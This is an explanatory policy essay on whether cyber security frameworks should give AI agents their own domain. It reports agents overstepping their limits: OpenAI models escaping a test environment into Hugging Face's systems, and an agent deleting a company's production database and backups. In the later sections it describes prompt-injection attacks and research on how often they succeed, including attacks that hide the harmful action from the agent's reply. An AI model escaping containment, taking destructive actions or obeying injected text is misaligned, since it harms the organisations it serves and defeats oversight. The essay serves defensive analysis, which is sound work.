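# Should national cyber security frameworks treat agentic AI as a separate security domain?

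## National cyber security frameworks and AI agents

A national cyber security framework is a set of security measures that a government agency publishes for organisations to follow, usually with a method for choosing among the measures and checking that they work. Frameworks often have separate parts for enterprise IT (an organisation's own office computers, servers and accounts), cloud services, and operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical processes such as supplying power and water). Each of these is a security domain, meaning an environment or technology with its own risks, its own measures and its own part of the framework.

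An AI agent is an AI model joined to tools, data, memory and permissions so that it can plan and act towards a goal with little human involvement. Agents complicate the division between security domains because an organisation can run one on its office network, in the cloud or next to industrial equipment. In June 2026 the Australian technology news site iTnews reported in *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security agency, was planning a framework that would treat enterprise IT, cloud, operational technology and perhaps agentic AI as distinct security domains. ASD launched the framework in October without a chapter for agents. Whether agents should have had one depends partly on what a chapter can do that a lesser document can't.

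### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

In Australia, different bodies write cyber security measures, make them compulsory and check compliance. ASD writes the measures, and the Department of Home Affairs makes some of them compulsory for government entities through its Protective Security Policy Framework. The Essential Eight is ASD's list of eight priority practices. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the department requires Maturity Level Two, the second of three levels, for the list's application hardening and patching practices.

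The Australian National Audit Office inspects agencies and has found shortfalls. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance* describes an audit in which the Department of Parliamentary Services fell short on seven of eight key controls, after years of being required to meet them. ASD also reports to Parliament each year on the whole federal government. In 2025, 22 per cent of entities were at an overall Maturity Level Two, according to IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026). Organisations that want an outside assessment can use a register of more than 400 assessors, though Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) notes that these assessors concentrate on governments and big businesses.

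Outside government, a framework is mostly advice until a regulator adopts it. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its new framework for Commonwealth entities, critical infrastructure operators and large organisations, but in its launch statement of 15 October 2026 it told all of them to keep meeting their current regulatory obligations until regulators announce changes.

The United States has a similar split. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes sets of controls for the federal government and a more general Cybersecurity Framework that any organisation may use. NIST says the framework's intended readers include regulators and other policymakers.

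A new chapter on agents would therefore bind almost nobody when first published. It would have practical force only once a department or regulator referred to it, and only if its measures were concrete enough for an auditor to test.

### Baselines, catalogues, profiles, overlays and guidance

People use "framework" for documents with quite different purposes. The shortest kind is the baseline, a small set of priority measures that a government expects of every organisation in scope. One example is the Essential Eight, whose eight measures include patching, multi-factor authentication and limits on administrator accounts.

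A control is a single security measure that an organisation can apply and an assessor can check. A control catalogue lists a great many controls, from which each organisation selects. NIST's SP 800-53 is the best-known example, and Australia's Information Security Manual serves a similar purpose. Lubell, in a paper for the Balisage conference series, describes how SP 800-53 works. NIST sorts the controls into families such as access control and configuration management. An organisation first rates the damage that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do to a given system. It then picks an initial set of controls to match that rating and adjusts the set until the remaining risk is acceptable.

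(American usage muddies the word "baseline" a little. NIST (2020) applies it to three ready-made selections from the catalogue, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and those are much longer than eight items.)

A profile starts from outcomes instead of controls. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, without prescribing how, and a profile selects and ranks them. A shared profile, which NIST calls a Community Profile, can cover a sector, a technology or a type of threat. One example is NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which was the subject of a NIST workshop in January 2026.

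An overlay similarly adapts a catalogue of controls to one kind of system through additions and changes. Under NIST's definition, an overlay can be stricter or looser than the baseline it modifies, so its writer can add missing controls or remove ones that make no sense for the system. In the project that produced NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the proposed use cases include a single agent and several agents working together. NIST ran the same project as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until 20 October 2026, when it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

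Agencies can also issue one-off guidance outside the existing frameworks. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It contains more than a hundred recommended practices, sorted by stage (designing, developing, deploying and operating an agent) but not ranked, so an organisation with the budget for only some of them would have to set its own priorities. A large part of the appeal of such guidance is that an agency can publish it quickly and without disrupting compliance programmes, but this also leaves auditors with little to hold an organisation to.

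### How far a framework can set a technology apart

These documents can be roughly ranked by how separately they treat a technology. At the lowest level, a framework does not mention the technology. AI was at this level in the Essential Eight. GovTech Review's *Updating the Essential Eight for the age of artificial intelligence* points out that the framework does not explicitly address the governance and security of AI systems. An organisation could still patch the server its agent ran on, but it had to work out the rest on its own.

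| Degree, weakest first | What an organisation gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | General measures, which it must adapt for itself | AI in the Essential Eight |
| Guidance document | Advice on the technology, outside the framework's own structure | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* |
| Controls in the common catalogue | Checkable measures for the technology, filed among all the others | A control on which tools an agent may call, under "access control" (hypothetical) |
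| Profile or overlay | A selection fitted to the technology, built on the common stock | NIST's planned overlays for single and multiple agents |
| Chapter | A part of its own, with its own risks and priorities, on a shared model | Cloud in the ASD Essentials |
| Framework of its own | A separate model, separate measures and separate assessment | A stand-alone national framework for agents (hypothetical) |

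For agents, the most important distinction is between an overlay and a chapter. An overlay modifies the existing catalogue. A chapter has its own account of the threats and its own priorities, which makes its subject a security domain. Even so, it isn't written from scratch. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the chapters of its *ASD Essentials* as applying one underlying model to different environments, so that an organisation that knows the enterprise IT chapter should be able to follow the cloud one.

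One technology can occupy several steps at once. Operational technology has a chapter in the Essentials, as well as a set of principles and a page of publications in the Australian Signals Directorate's list, *ASD's cyber security frameworks*. The highest step that a government has published is the most informative, because almost every important technology has a guidance document somewhere.

A framework can treat a technology separately without making that treatment compulsory. In Australia in late 2026, for example, the Essentials has chapters, but the standing obligations still refer to the Essential Eight, so a government department's duties come from a list drawn up before agents existed. One compulsory control may change more behaviour than a voluntary chapter.

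### What an agent is made of

An agent is built around a model, normally a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model can't open a file or send an email by itself. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, provides the tools to do so, along with memory, permissions and limits. It sends the model instructions and information, then reads the output. If the output requests a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

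Tools are what the harness can operate for the model, such as a search function, a payment system or a command line. Data sources supply facts from outside the model. Memory carries notes from one step, or one job, to the next. Permissions determine which tools and records the agent can reach and what it can do with them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list much the same parts and add the "trigger", a condition that starts the agent working. They also note that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, so the number of agents running may differ from the number installed.

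Suppose a customer complains to a phone company that it charged her twice in March. Her ticket is the trigger. The harness assembles the model's first input from the company's instructions, the customer's message and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to look up the account, the harness runs the search with the agent's credentials, and the record shows two identical charges. The model then requests the refund policy, a data source, which allows refunds under $100 without approval. A note in memory shows that the customer had the same problem in January. The model requests a $60 refund, and the harness confirms that the amount is within the agent's permissions and sends the request to the payment system. The model then writes a reply and closes the ticket. No employee has read any of this, and no programmer set the order of the steps, which would have been different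 for a different complaint.

The model receives both the customer's message and the company's instructions as text. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. A dishonest customer might write in the ticket that the company has already approved a year's credit. The agencies give the example of a phishing email written to get an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

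The standard protection is least privilege, a long-established rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The phone company's agent, for example, might be able to read one customer's billing record at a time and issue refunds of up to $100, but not export the customer database. An injected instruction can still succeed, but these limits reduce the damage it can do.

One scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance also involves a ticket-handling agent. An organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing it, and grants broad access when the system starts up. An attacker then compromises the component without touching the model. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, it can call account-management functions that should require a fresh check for every request. The network has few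 internal barriers, so the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen. Little of it depends on AI, since an unreviewed component, stale permissions and a flat network would also be a bad combination in a conventional web application.

### Chatbots, scripts and agents

A chatbot and an agent may use the same model, but the chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do about it. An agent that gets a refund policy wrong pays out the money, whereas a chatbot only gives someone a wrong answer. In a statement of 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate similarly distinguished systems that mainly generate information for human review from systems that make decisions, use tools and take actions with limited human intervention.

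Companies have let fixed automation scripts issue refunds for decades, but a programmer chose every step those scripts take. A script might refund one of two matching charges and pass any other ticket to a human. A tester can read through the branches and know what the script will do with each kind of input. The tester can't do this with an agent, and even running the agent twice may not show what it will do next time, because, according to the joint guidance, an agent may take different actions in response to prompts that look identical. Most of the security argument comes from the way an agent combines a script's ability to act with a chatbot's openness to whatever anyone types.

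The boundaries between chat assistants, scripts and agents are blurred. A chat assistant with a web search tool does a little of what an agent does, and a script may use a model for one difficult step. For security, a product's label matters less than what its permissions allow and how many of its steps a person fixed in advance.

### Attackers' AI, defenders' AI and agents that need securing

Officials writing about AI and cyber security often cover three subjects together: attackers who use AI, defenders who use AI, and AI systems that an organisation has to secure like anything else it runs. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published on 27 May 2026 covers all three. It has a passage on criminals who automate reconnaissance, a long section on how security teams can use AI to find flaws and sort alerts, and advice on restricting what AI tools can access. ASD's annual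 threat report in October covered a similar mix. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* quotes the report on attackers who exploit vulnerabilities at greater speed and scale and on new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents". It also mentions that ASD used AI tools to help compile the report.

There are good reasons to cover all three together, since the same security officer has to deal with them. But the question of a separate security domain concerns only the agents that an organisation must secure, and evidence about attackers' AI doesn't settle it. If attackers find and exploit flaws in hours instead of days, the remedy is to patch faster and expose less, which existing frameworks already require. The Department of Home Affairs likewise referred agencies to the Essential Eight and the Information Security Manual in its 2026 advisory on frontier AI,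 and told them they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected, iTnews reported.

IDM reports that Ghaith Kayed, a cyber strategist, thinks the Essential Eight was built for conventional malware and phishing, not for AI-driven threats. He proposes an "Essential Ten", with added controls for the integrity of AI systems and the provenance of data. His criticism and his proposal may both be right, but the criticism is a poor argument for the proposal because it concerns attackers' AI, while the added controls would protect the organisation's own.

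The subjects overlap in two places. First, a company that buys an agent to watch its network also has one more agent to secure, and that agent may well have wide access because a security tool needs to see much of the network to be useful. The second overlap is the episode behind the July statement by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). During a test of maximum cyber capability, OpenAI's models left their intended test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. ASD took the event as a sign of growing offensive capability, grounds for tighter limits on agents, and a reminder of what agents could do for defenders. Only OpenAI's failure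 to contain agents it was running itself bears on whether agents need a security domain of their own, because Hugging Face faced an intrusion, for which the usual defences were the relevant ones.

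## Why enterprise IT, cloud and operational technology are separated, and what agents change in each

The Essential Eight began as a list for office computers. Chris Horlyck, head of cyber security resilience at ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), told iTnews that this was its main limitation, because the list dates from a time when few organisations relied on the cloud. ASD's replacement has separate chapters for cloud and for operational technology (OT). The reasons for separating them are the best available guide to what would justify a chapter for agents.

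### Why cloud has its own rules

An organisation with its own servers has to secure everything from the lock on the server room to the accounts on the database. A cloud provider takes over some of that work, depending on the service. A company that rents a virtual server normally still patches the operating system, whereas the provider of a rented email service does the patching and the company still decides who gets an account. Guidance on patching operating systems is therefore useful to a company with a virtual server but not to one that only rents email.

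The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) publication *Cloud Computing Security for Cloud Service Providers* (2021) describes reducing cloud risk as a responsibility shared by the customer, or tenant, the provider and the provider's subcontractors. ASD wrote a companion publication for tenants because the two sides have different jobs. In its advice to executives, ASD divides security functions into those the customer performs, those the provider performs and those they perform together. It recommends services that leave as much as possible to the provider, which has more security resources and knows its own systems, but it warns customers that they can't outsource the risk and are still accountable if the provider loses the data.

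Horlyck's other reason was that cloud services offer controls that on-premises systems lack. He didn't list them for iTnews, but one likely example, from the advice to executives, is managed credentials that expire quickly instead of lasting for months or years. A thief who copies one has little time to use it. An organisation could build such a system on its own premises, but a cloud customer may only need to turn on a feature.

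Cloud also has boundaries that an assessor can identify. Under arrangements set out by the Australian Signals Directorate (2020), an independent assessor examines a provider and a stated list of its services against the Information Security Manual, Australia's control catalogue. Government agencies considering a service can read the report. Because the provider's share of the security work has already been assessed, the agency can concentrate on its own.

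Cloud could have been handled without a separate chapter. For years, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) relied on cloud guidance outside the Essential Eight, although that guidance left organisations to work out their own priorities. Its publication for cloud tenants lists measures "in no particular order of prioritisation" (ASD, 2025). Britain kept cloud inside its baseline scheme, Cyber Essentials. *Explaining the shared responsibility model* (Waterfall, 2022) tells organisations to apply the scheme's five controls to all their cloud services as well. British organisations divide security work with their providers as Australian ones do, and the scheme explains that division instead of adding a separate set of controls.

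### Why operational technology has its own rules

A fault in an office system can lose data or money, while a fault in the operational technology (OT) that runs a pumping station can flood a street or cut off a hospital's water. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which uses the word "safety" only for physical safety. Its examples of what OT controls include dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic.

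OT operators tend to put safety and availability ahead of confidentiality because their systems control physical processes. An office security team that suspects an intruder on a server can disconnect it and accept the disruption to staff. At a water utility, disconnecting the controller might itself cause an accident, so operators may keep suspect equipment running until they can stop the process in an orderly way.

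The equipment is also old. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Why Knowing Your Technology Matters Before A Cyber-attack* (2026) that companies buy machinery to run for many years and that the software controlling it can be just as old. An update may disable a machine, and replacing it may mean halting production or redesigning the processes around it. Prompt patching, a priority for office computers, can therefore be bad advice here, and operators rely more on keeping attackers away from equipment they can't fix. The Australian Signals Directorate issued principles for connecting OT securely in January 2026 and added advice on isolating it from other networks in July. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports a lab test in which AI models playing the attacker got from a compromised perimeter to an industrial control network in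 just over 16 minutes, a speed that makes isolation more valuable.

OT can need its own security guidance even when it shares the same principles as enterprise IT. Zero trust, for example, means checking every user, device and communication on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside the network. This applies to both laptops and turbines, but an engineer with a twenty-year-old controller needs different instructions for carrying it out. The US National Security Agency published a version for OT in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, and CISA and several federal departments had published their own in April.

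### Five tests for a separate domain

The two cases suggest five tests for a separate security domain. Its assets should differ from those in other domains, and so should the threats to them. It should need measures that other parts of the framework lack, and it should divide responsibility for those measures in its own way. An assessor should also be able to tell what is inside the domain.

| Test | Cloud | Operational technology |
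|---|---|---|
| Distinct assets | Weak: largely the same data and software, on rented machines | Strong: pumps, breakers and the controllers that run them |
| Distinct threats | Partial: an attacker can also come in through the provider | Partial: familiar intrusions, but with physical results |
| Distinct measures | Strong: provider-managed identities and credentials | Strong: isolation, and fallback to manual operation |
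| Distinct split of responsibility | Strong: customer and provider | Partial: the operator, with help from equipment vendors |
| A boundary an assessor can draw | Strong: the contract and the list of services in scope | Fairly strong: the plant network and its gateways |

Neither cloud nor OT passes every test easily. Cloud does poorly on assets, and OT's division of responsibility is much like that of any company with specialised suppliers. But both do well on measures and have a usable boundary, the two things a chapter needs most. A chapter with no measures of its own would repeat the others, and organisations would argue about whether a chapter with no boundary applied to them. Differences in assets, threats and responsibility matter mainly because they tend to call for different measures.

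The boundary matters more in Australia than it used to, because an assessor can't rate an area without knowing what belongs to it. iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder* explains that organisations under the new framework report on their security area by area and support their ratings with evidence such as independent testing.

### What agents change in enterprise IT

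An office agent typically uses access that somebody already has to a mailbox, a shared drive or customer records. Amit Singh, chief executive of Omnissa, told Mathur in *AI is moving from something we use, to acting on our behalf* that a laptop that once supported one employee could soon support dozens of agents, many with that employee's permissions. Omnissa sells software for securing such agents, so Singh has a commercial interest in the prediction, but even one agent with those permissions creates a risk. Suppose a finance officer can open 40,000 files and opens about thirty on a normal day. Her excess access does little harm because she has no reason to use it. An agent with the same access could search all 40,000 files in an afternoon, and if a malicious email had changed its instructions, it might send out what it found.

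The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that a poorly designed AI system can open new attack paths through excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs, or automated actions without adequate safeguards. Excessive access is a long-standing problem in enterprise IT, and least privilege is the standard answer. Untrusted input is also familiar, but before agents, a malicious email had to deceive a person or exploit a software flaw to do harm.

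IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent deleted a production database and its backups at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses. The agent was doing a routine task and deleted them in response to credentials that didn't match. According to the company's chief executive, it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking a user to confirm them. If he is right, two ordinary precautions would have limited the damage: a narrower permission, and backups that the same account couldn't delete.

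Australia's Information Security Manual already includes AI measures. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* reports that the December 2025 edition added requirements on fine-grained permissions, role-based access, output filtering and limits on request rates. In March 2026 ASD added a requirement that boards or executive committees ensure AI is secure, controllable and under human supervision. These requirements are general, so an agent's owner can apply them in an office or a data centre.

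An agent's actions are harder to trace than a person's. ITWeb's *What agentic NetOps actually means* summarises a paper by SANS, a security training organisation, on agents that manage networks. AlgoSec, which sells network security software, sponsored the paper. According to the paper, monitoring at the edge of a network can't show who initiated an action, under whose authority, against which data and with what scope. If the finance officer's agent uses her account, the log contains her name whether she or the agent opened the file.

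### What agents change in the cloud

Dividing responsibility for cloud security between a customer and a provider was already complicated, and agents can add more parties. A company might buy an agent from a software firm that runs it on a large cloud platform and uses an AI developer's model. If the agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the fault could be in the company's permissions, the software firm's harness, the platform's handling of credentials or the developer's model, and each party could plausibly blame another.

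CISA and ASD's ACSC deal with this problem by extending existing cloud arrangements. They want customers' cloud contracts to state who is responsible for AI security, including access controls, audits and incident response. They also want providers to document their AI-specific obligations alongside the usual division of responsibility. That is sensible, but a small customer may have little power to change a large provider's contract.

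An agent in the cloud usually reaches other systems with a delegated token, a credential that lets software act for a user or organisation without holding a password. ASD's advice on short-lived credentials and least privilege applies directly to these tokens, but it works less well for agents than for people. A token that expires after an hour tightly restricts someone clicking through a website, but an agent may make thousands of requests in that time. A valid token also establishes only that the agent is allowed to make a request, not that the user wanted it made.

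The provider may also replace the model, and the agent may then handle the same task differently even though the customer's permissions and settings have not changed. Cloud customers are used to software that changes without their involvement, but they are less used to updates that change which actions the software takes. Tests run before the update may no longer be a good guide to what the agent will do.

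### AI in operational technology and the December 2025 guidance

The December 2025 guidance opens with two examples of how AI can go wrong in OT: a model of the industrial process may drift, and an AI system may bypass a safety process.

Drift happens when a plant changes but the model isn't updated. Suppose a model has learned what a healthy pump sounds like from three years of readings, and the utility then fits a new motor that vibrates differently. The model may report a fault that isn't there, or miss a real one because its signs have changed too. Drift isn't specific to agents, since it can also affect a simple predictive model that only displays its results on a dashboard. An agent makes drift more dangerous because it can act on the bad prediction.

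A bypassed safety process is more directly dangerous. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that an attacker may manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get around safety measures. They also doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, partly because it can fabricate plausible information. They say operators "almost certainly should not" use large language models to make safety decisions in OT.

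The nine authoring agencies come from seven countries. CISA, the National Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation signed for the United States, alongside the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security companies contributed. The guidance is voluntary and leaves existing legal obligations as they are. It has four principles:

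- **Understand AI.** Operators should learn the risks, define who is responsible for what over the system's life, and train staff to check its outputs. The agencies suggest other sensors for this purpose, including human senses.
- **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Operators should ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI, and they should control what data leaves the plant. In a worked example, an operator wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and would count the system a success if it reduced downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent.
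- **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Operators should fold AI into their existing security processes and test it away from live equipment.
- **Embed safety and security practices into AI and AI-enabled OT systems.** Operators should keep humans involved in critical decisions, log inputs and outputs, and have a way back to conventional or manual control.

The agencies give agents only a little separate attention. They include agents in the scope because they raise more complex safety and security questions. The agencies then place types of AI on the Purdue Model, a layered map of industrial networks. Level 0 has the sensors and motors, level 1 the controllers, levels 2 and 3 the supervisory systems, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. Predictive models typically operate at levels 0 to 3. Agents and language models appear at the business levels, where they may work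 on data exported from the plant.

Most of the measures apply to AI in general. The most relevant to agents is a requirement that logs identify an AI system separately from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell which actions the AI took. Others would limit what an agent could reach. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI system never has a standing connection into the OT network, and they want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

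The guidance is some evidence for keeping agents within the existing domains, because it tells operators to integrate AI systems like any new OT system and to assess them through their existing security frameworks. But nine agencies also thought operators needed 25 pages of additional explanation, and the guidance notes that current international AI standards are broadly aligned to IT environments. An operator who applied only the usual OT rules or only the usual AI standards would miss part of the problem.

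### A maintenance agent and a pump

A hypothetical water utility shows how the rules of the three environments interact. One of its pumps starts when pressure in the pipe falls to 300 kilopascals and stops at 450. A technician reports that the pump is switching on and off every few minutes, which wears out the motor. The utility's maintenance agent, hosted in the cloud, reads tickets and proposes changes to equipment settings but can't make those changes itself.

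| Step | Environment whose rules apply |
|---|---|
| The technician files a ticket in the utility's business system | Enterprise IT |
| The harness fetches the ticket with a delegated token | Enterprise IT and cloud |
| The harness sends the ticket to a model that a provider hosts | Cloud |
| The plant pushes pressure readings to a data store that the agent can read | OT until the data leaves the plant, then cloud |
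| The model proposes lowering the starting pressure to 250 kilopascals, so that the pump starts less often | Cloud |
| An engineer reviews the proposal | OT |
| The engineer enters the new value in the pump controller | OT |

The utility covers some things twice. The token falls under both the office's account rules and the cloud's credential rules. The office team might review accounts once a year, while the cloud team wants credentials to expire within the hour, so somebody has to decide which rule the agent follows. The pressure readings are protected on both sides of the plant boundary. There are probably also three sets of logs, each with a different owner. This duplication costs money, and it can also lead each team to think another is managing the agent. A&O Shearman finds a similar problem in companies without any AI, where links between business systems and machinery cross team boundaries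 and often no one sees the whole chain until an incident.

Other risks may not be covered by any of the three domains. Any employee, and perhaps any contractor, can write an office ticket, but only a few engineers may change a pressure setting in the plant. The agent turns text from the ticket into a proposed setting. If someone writes in a ticket that the manufacturer has approved a starting pressure of 150, the model might repeat the number in its proposal, with a fluent explanation of the benefits for the motor. The office system has checked that the writer had an account, the cloud service has checked the token, and the plant will check that an engineer approved the change, but nobody has to check where the 150 came from.

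The utility may also miss a change in the agent. If an engineer wants to alter the pump controller's program, the plant's change process requires a review. If the AI provider updates its model and the agent's proposals become less cautious, the pump may run differently without a review. The December guidance partly covers this gap by recommending that operators validate AI systems continuously and watch for changes that affect safety. But the guidance is voluntary, and the model changes on a provider's computer that the plant's engineers may never see.

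Network isolation does little to stop the false number. A one-way connection would prevent the agent from writing to the controller, but the bad setting still reaches the pump because an engineer reads it on a screen and types it in. The engineer's review is therefore the main protection, but CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms can distract operators and add to their mental load, and that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need to work without it. An engineer who has approved two hundred good proposals may check the next one less carefully.

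The plant could use a cheaper and older protection by programming the controller to refuse any starting pressure below, say, 220 kilopascals, whoever or whatever suggested it. That would stop the proposed 150 without a rule that mentions AI. It wouldn't stop a proposal of 225 that leaves houses at the top of a hill with very little water. To catch that, the utility could have the harness attach a source to every number it proposes, and reject a setting whose only source is a ticket. This rule doesn't clearly belong in a document about office computers, cloud accounts or pumps. It could go in a chapter for agents, but a control in the common catalogue would serve the same purpose.

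### A fourth environment, or something that runs through three

Every part of the maintenance agent is in an environment that already has rules. The tickets belong to enterprise IT, the harness and model run in the cloud, and the pump is OT. On this evidence, agents look more like software that can appear in any of the three environments and connect them than like a fourth environment. That alone doesn't rule out a chapter on agents, because ASD has a chapter for each environment even though enterprise IT and cloud overlap. A company's email, for example, is an office system and often also a cloud service.

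Agents do only moderately well on the five tests. An agent has some assets that most software lacks, such as standing instructions, memory and a list of tools it may call, but these are files and settings on ordinary servers. Prompt injection is the strongest candidate for a distinct threat. Responsibility is divided among more parties than in cloud, but in much the same way, and CISA and ASD's ACSC compare it to the hybrid ownership of cloud systems. Some measures seem specific to agents, such as the check on where a proposed setting came from, but there may not be enough of them to fill a chapter. David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government should modify its existing policies to explain what they mean for an agent, which would need no new domain.

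The hardest test for a separate agentic AI domain is defining its boundary. If the domain includes everything an agent can reach, it covers the utility's tickets, cloud account and pump, and the new chapter absorbs the existing ones. If it includes only the model, it leaves out the tools and permissions that make a bad output dangerous. The harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions, is a better boundary. An organisation that runs its own harnesses can list them and show an assessor their settings. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* also identifies the harness as an influence on security, governance and operational risk.

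A script that calls a model once is a borderline case. Suppose the utility has a script that sends each new ticket to a model to be labelled as leak, billing or other, then forwards it to the matching team. A dishonest customer might get a ticket mislabelled, but at worst the wrong team would read it. An assessor could reasonably leave this script out of an agent domain because a programmer fixed every action in advance.

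Changing one line would make the script ask the model for a command and run whatever comes back. The script would still call the model only once, with no memory and no real planning, so it would barely fit the usual definition of an agent. Yet a malicious ticket could make it delete a server, and an assessor who counted model calls would approve it. A better test is what range of actions a model's output can trigger without a person's approval. The drawback is that this is a matter of degree, and two assessors might disagree about a script that could run any of forty commands.

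A software service with a built-in agent creates a different problem. Suppose the vendor of the utility's ticketing service adds an agent that answers customers and closes duplicate tickets. The utility now has an agent it never installed. The vendor controls the harness, the instructions and the choice of model. The utility controls which data it puts into the service, what access it grants and perhaps whether the feature is on. The utility's assessor can't inspect the harness.

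ASD's method for cloud services would suit this case fairly well. An independent assessor could examine the vendor and its service, including the agent, and the utility could read the report. But a report written before the vendor added the agent would describe a different product. Vendors of industrial equipment are also building AI into their devices. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to demand details of these features, find out where the models run, and make sure they can turn the features off.

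A chapter for agents would therefore need separate guidance for organisations that run their own harness and those that use one inside a vendor's product. Organisations with their own harness could test it, restrict its tools and keep its logs. The vendor's customers would mostly have to rely on contract terms, the vendor's assessment and their own permissions, all of which ASD's cloud guidance already covers.

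## Prompt injection and agent identity as reasons for separate treatment

In June 2026 Chris Horlyck of ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre gave iTnews two reasons why agentic AI might get its own chapter: prompt injection, and the distinct identity and access requirements of non-person entities. He thought both problems differed enough from those that conventional controls address to need separate treatment. A non-person entity is anything other than a human that holds an identity and access rights on a network, which includes agents but also the account that a backup program has used for twenty years. Horlyck's case is stronger on prompt injection than on identity.

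### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname and builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types SQL after the surname may get the database to run it. Programmers have a reliable fix, the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a surname to look up and doesn't run any SQL it contains.

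*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, have no equivalent for language models. A database engine executes instructions and looks up data, so a parameterised query can keep the two separate. A model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process limits which parts of the sequence can act as instructions. In the post's example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve it.

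Developers can label the untrusted text, train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or run a detector on all input. David C sees all three as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. The labels are just more tokens, which a well-trained model usually respects. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program induced to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks an organisation can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and should avoid using a model where it can't tolerate the remaining risk. He is judging current language models, and says only that a complete fix may never come.

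### How often attacks on agents succeed

Researchers usually measure prompt injection by giving an agent an ordinary task, planting an instruction in something it will read, and counting how often the agent obeys that instruction. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. The defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) included two that rearrange the prompt. One puts markers around trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks, succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. An automated attacker that kept searching for wording that worked succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. Human attackers succeeded 265 times against one defence and 178 times against the other.

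Other comparisons show a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7 per cent with fixed attacks to 41.8 per cent with adaptive ones. On another small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. By contrast, *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that its filter held up against an adaptive method, but the developers were testing their own product against only one such method. Buyers should therefore ask what kind of attacks a vendor's figures are based on.

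The largest recent test to rely on human attackers was a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

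Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They knew the exact action they had to cause and could see the preceding conversation, which a real attacker normally can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked against each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. Minor variations on one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

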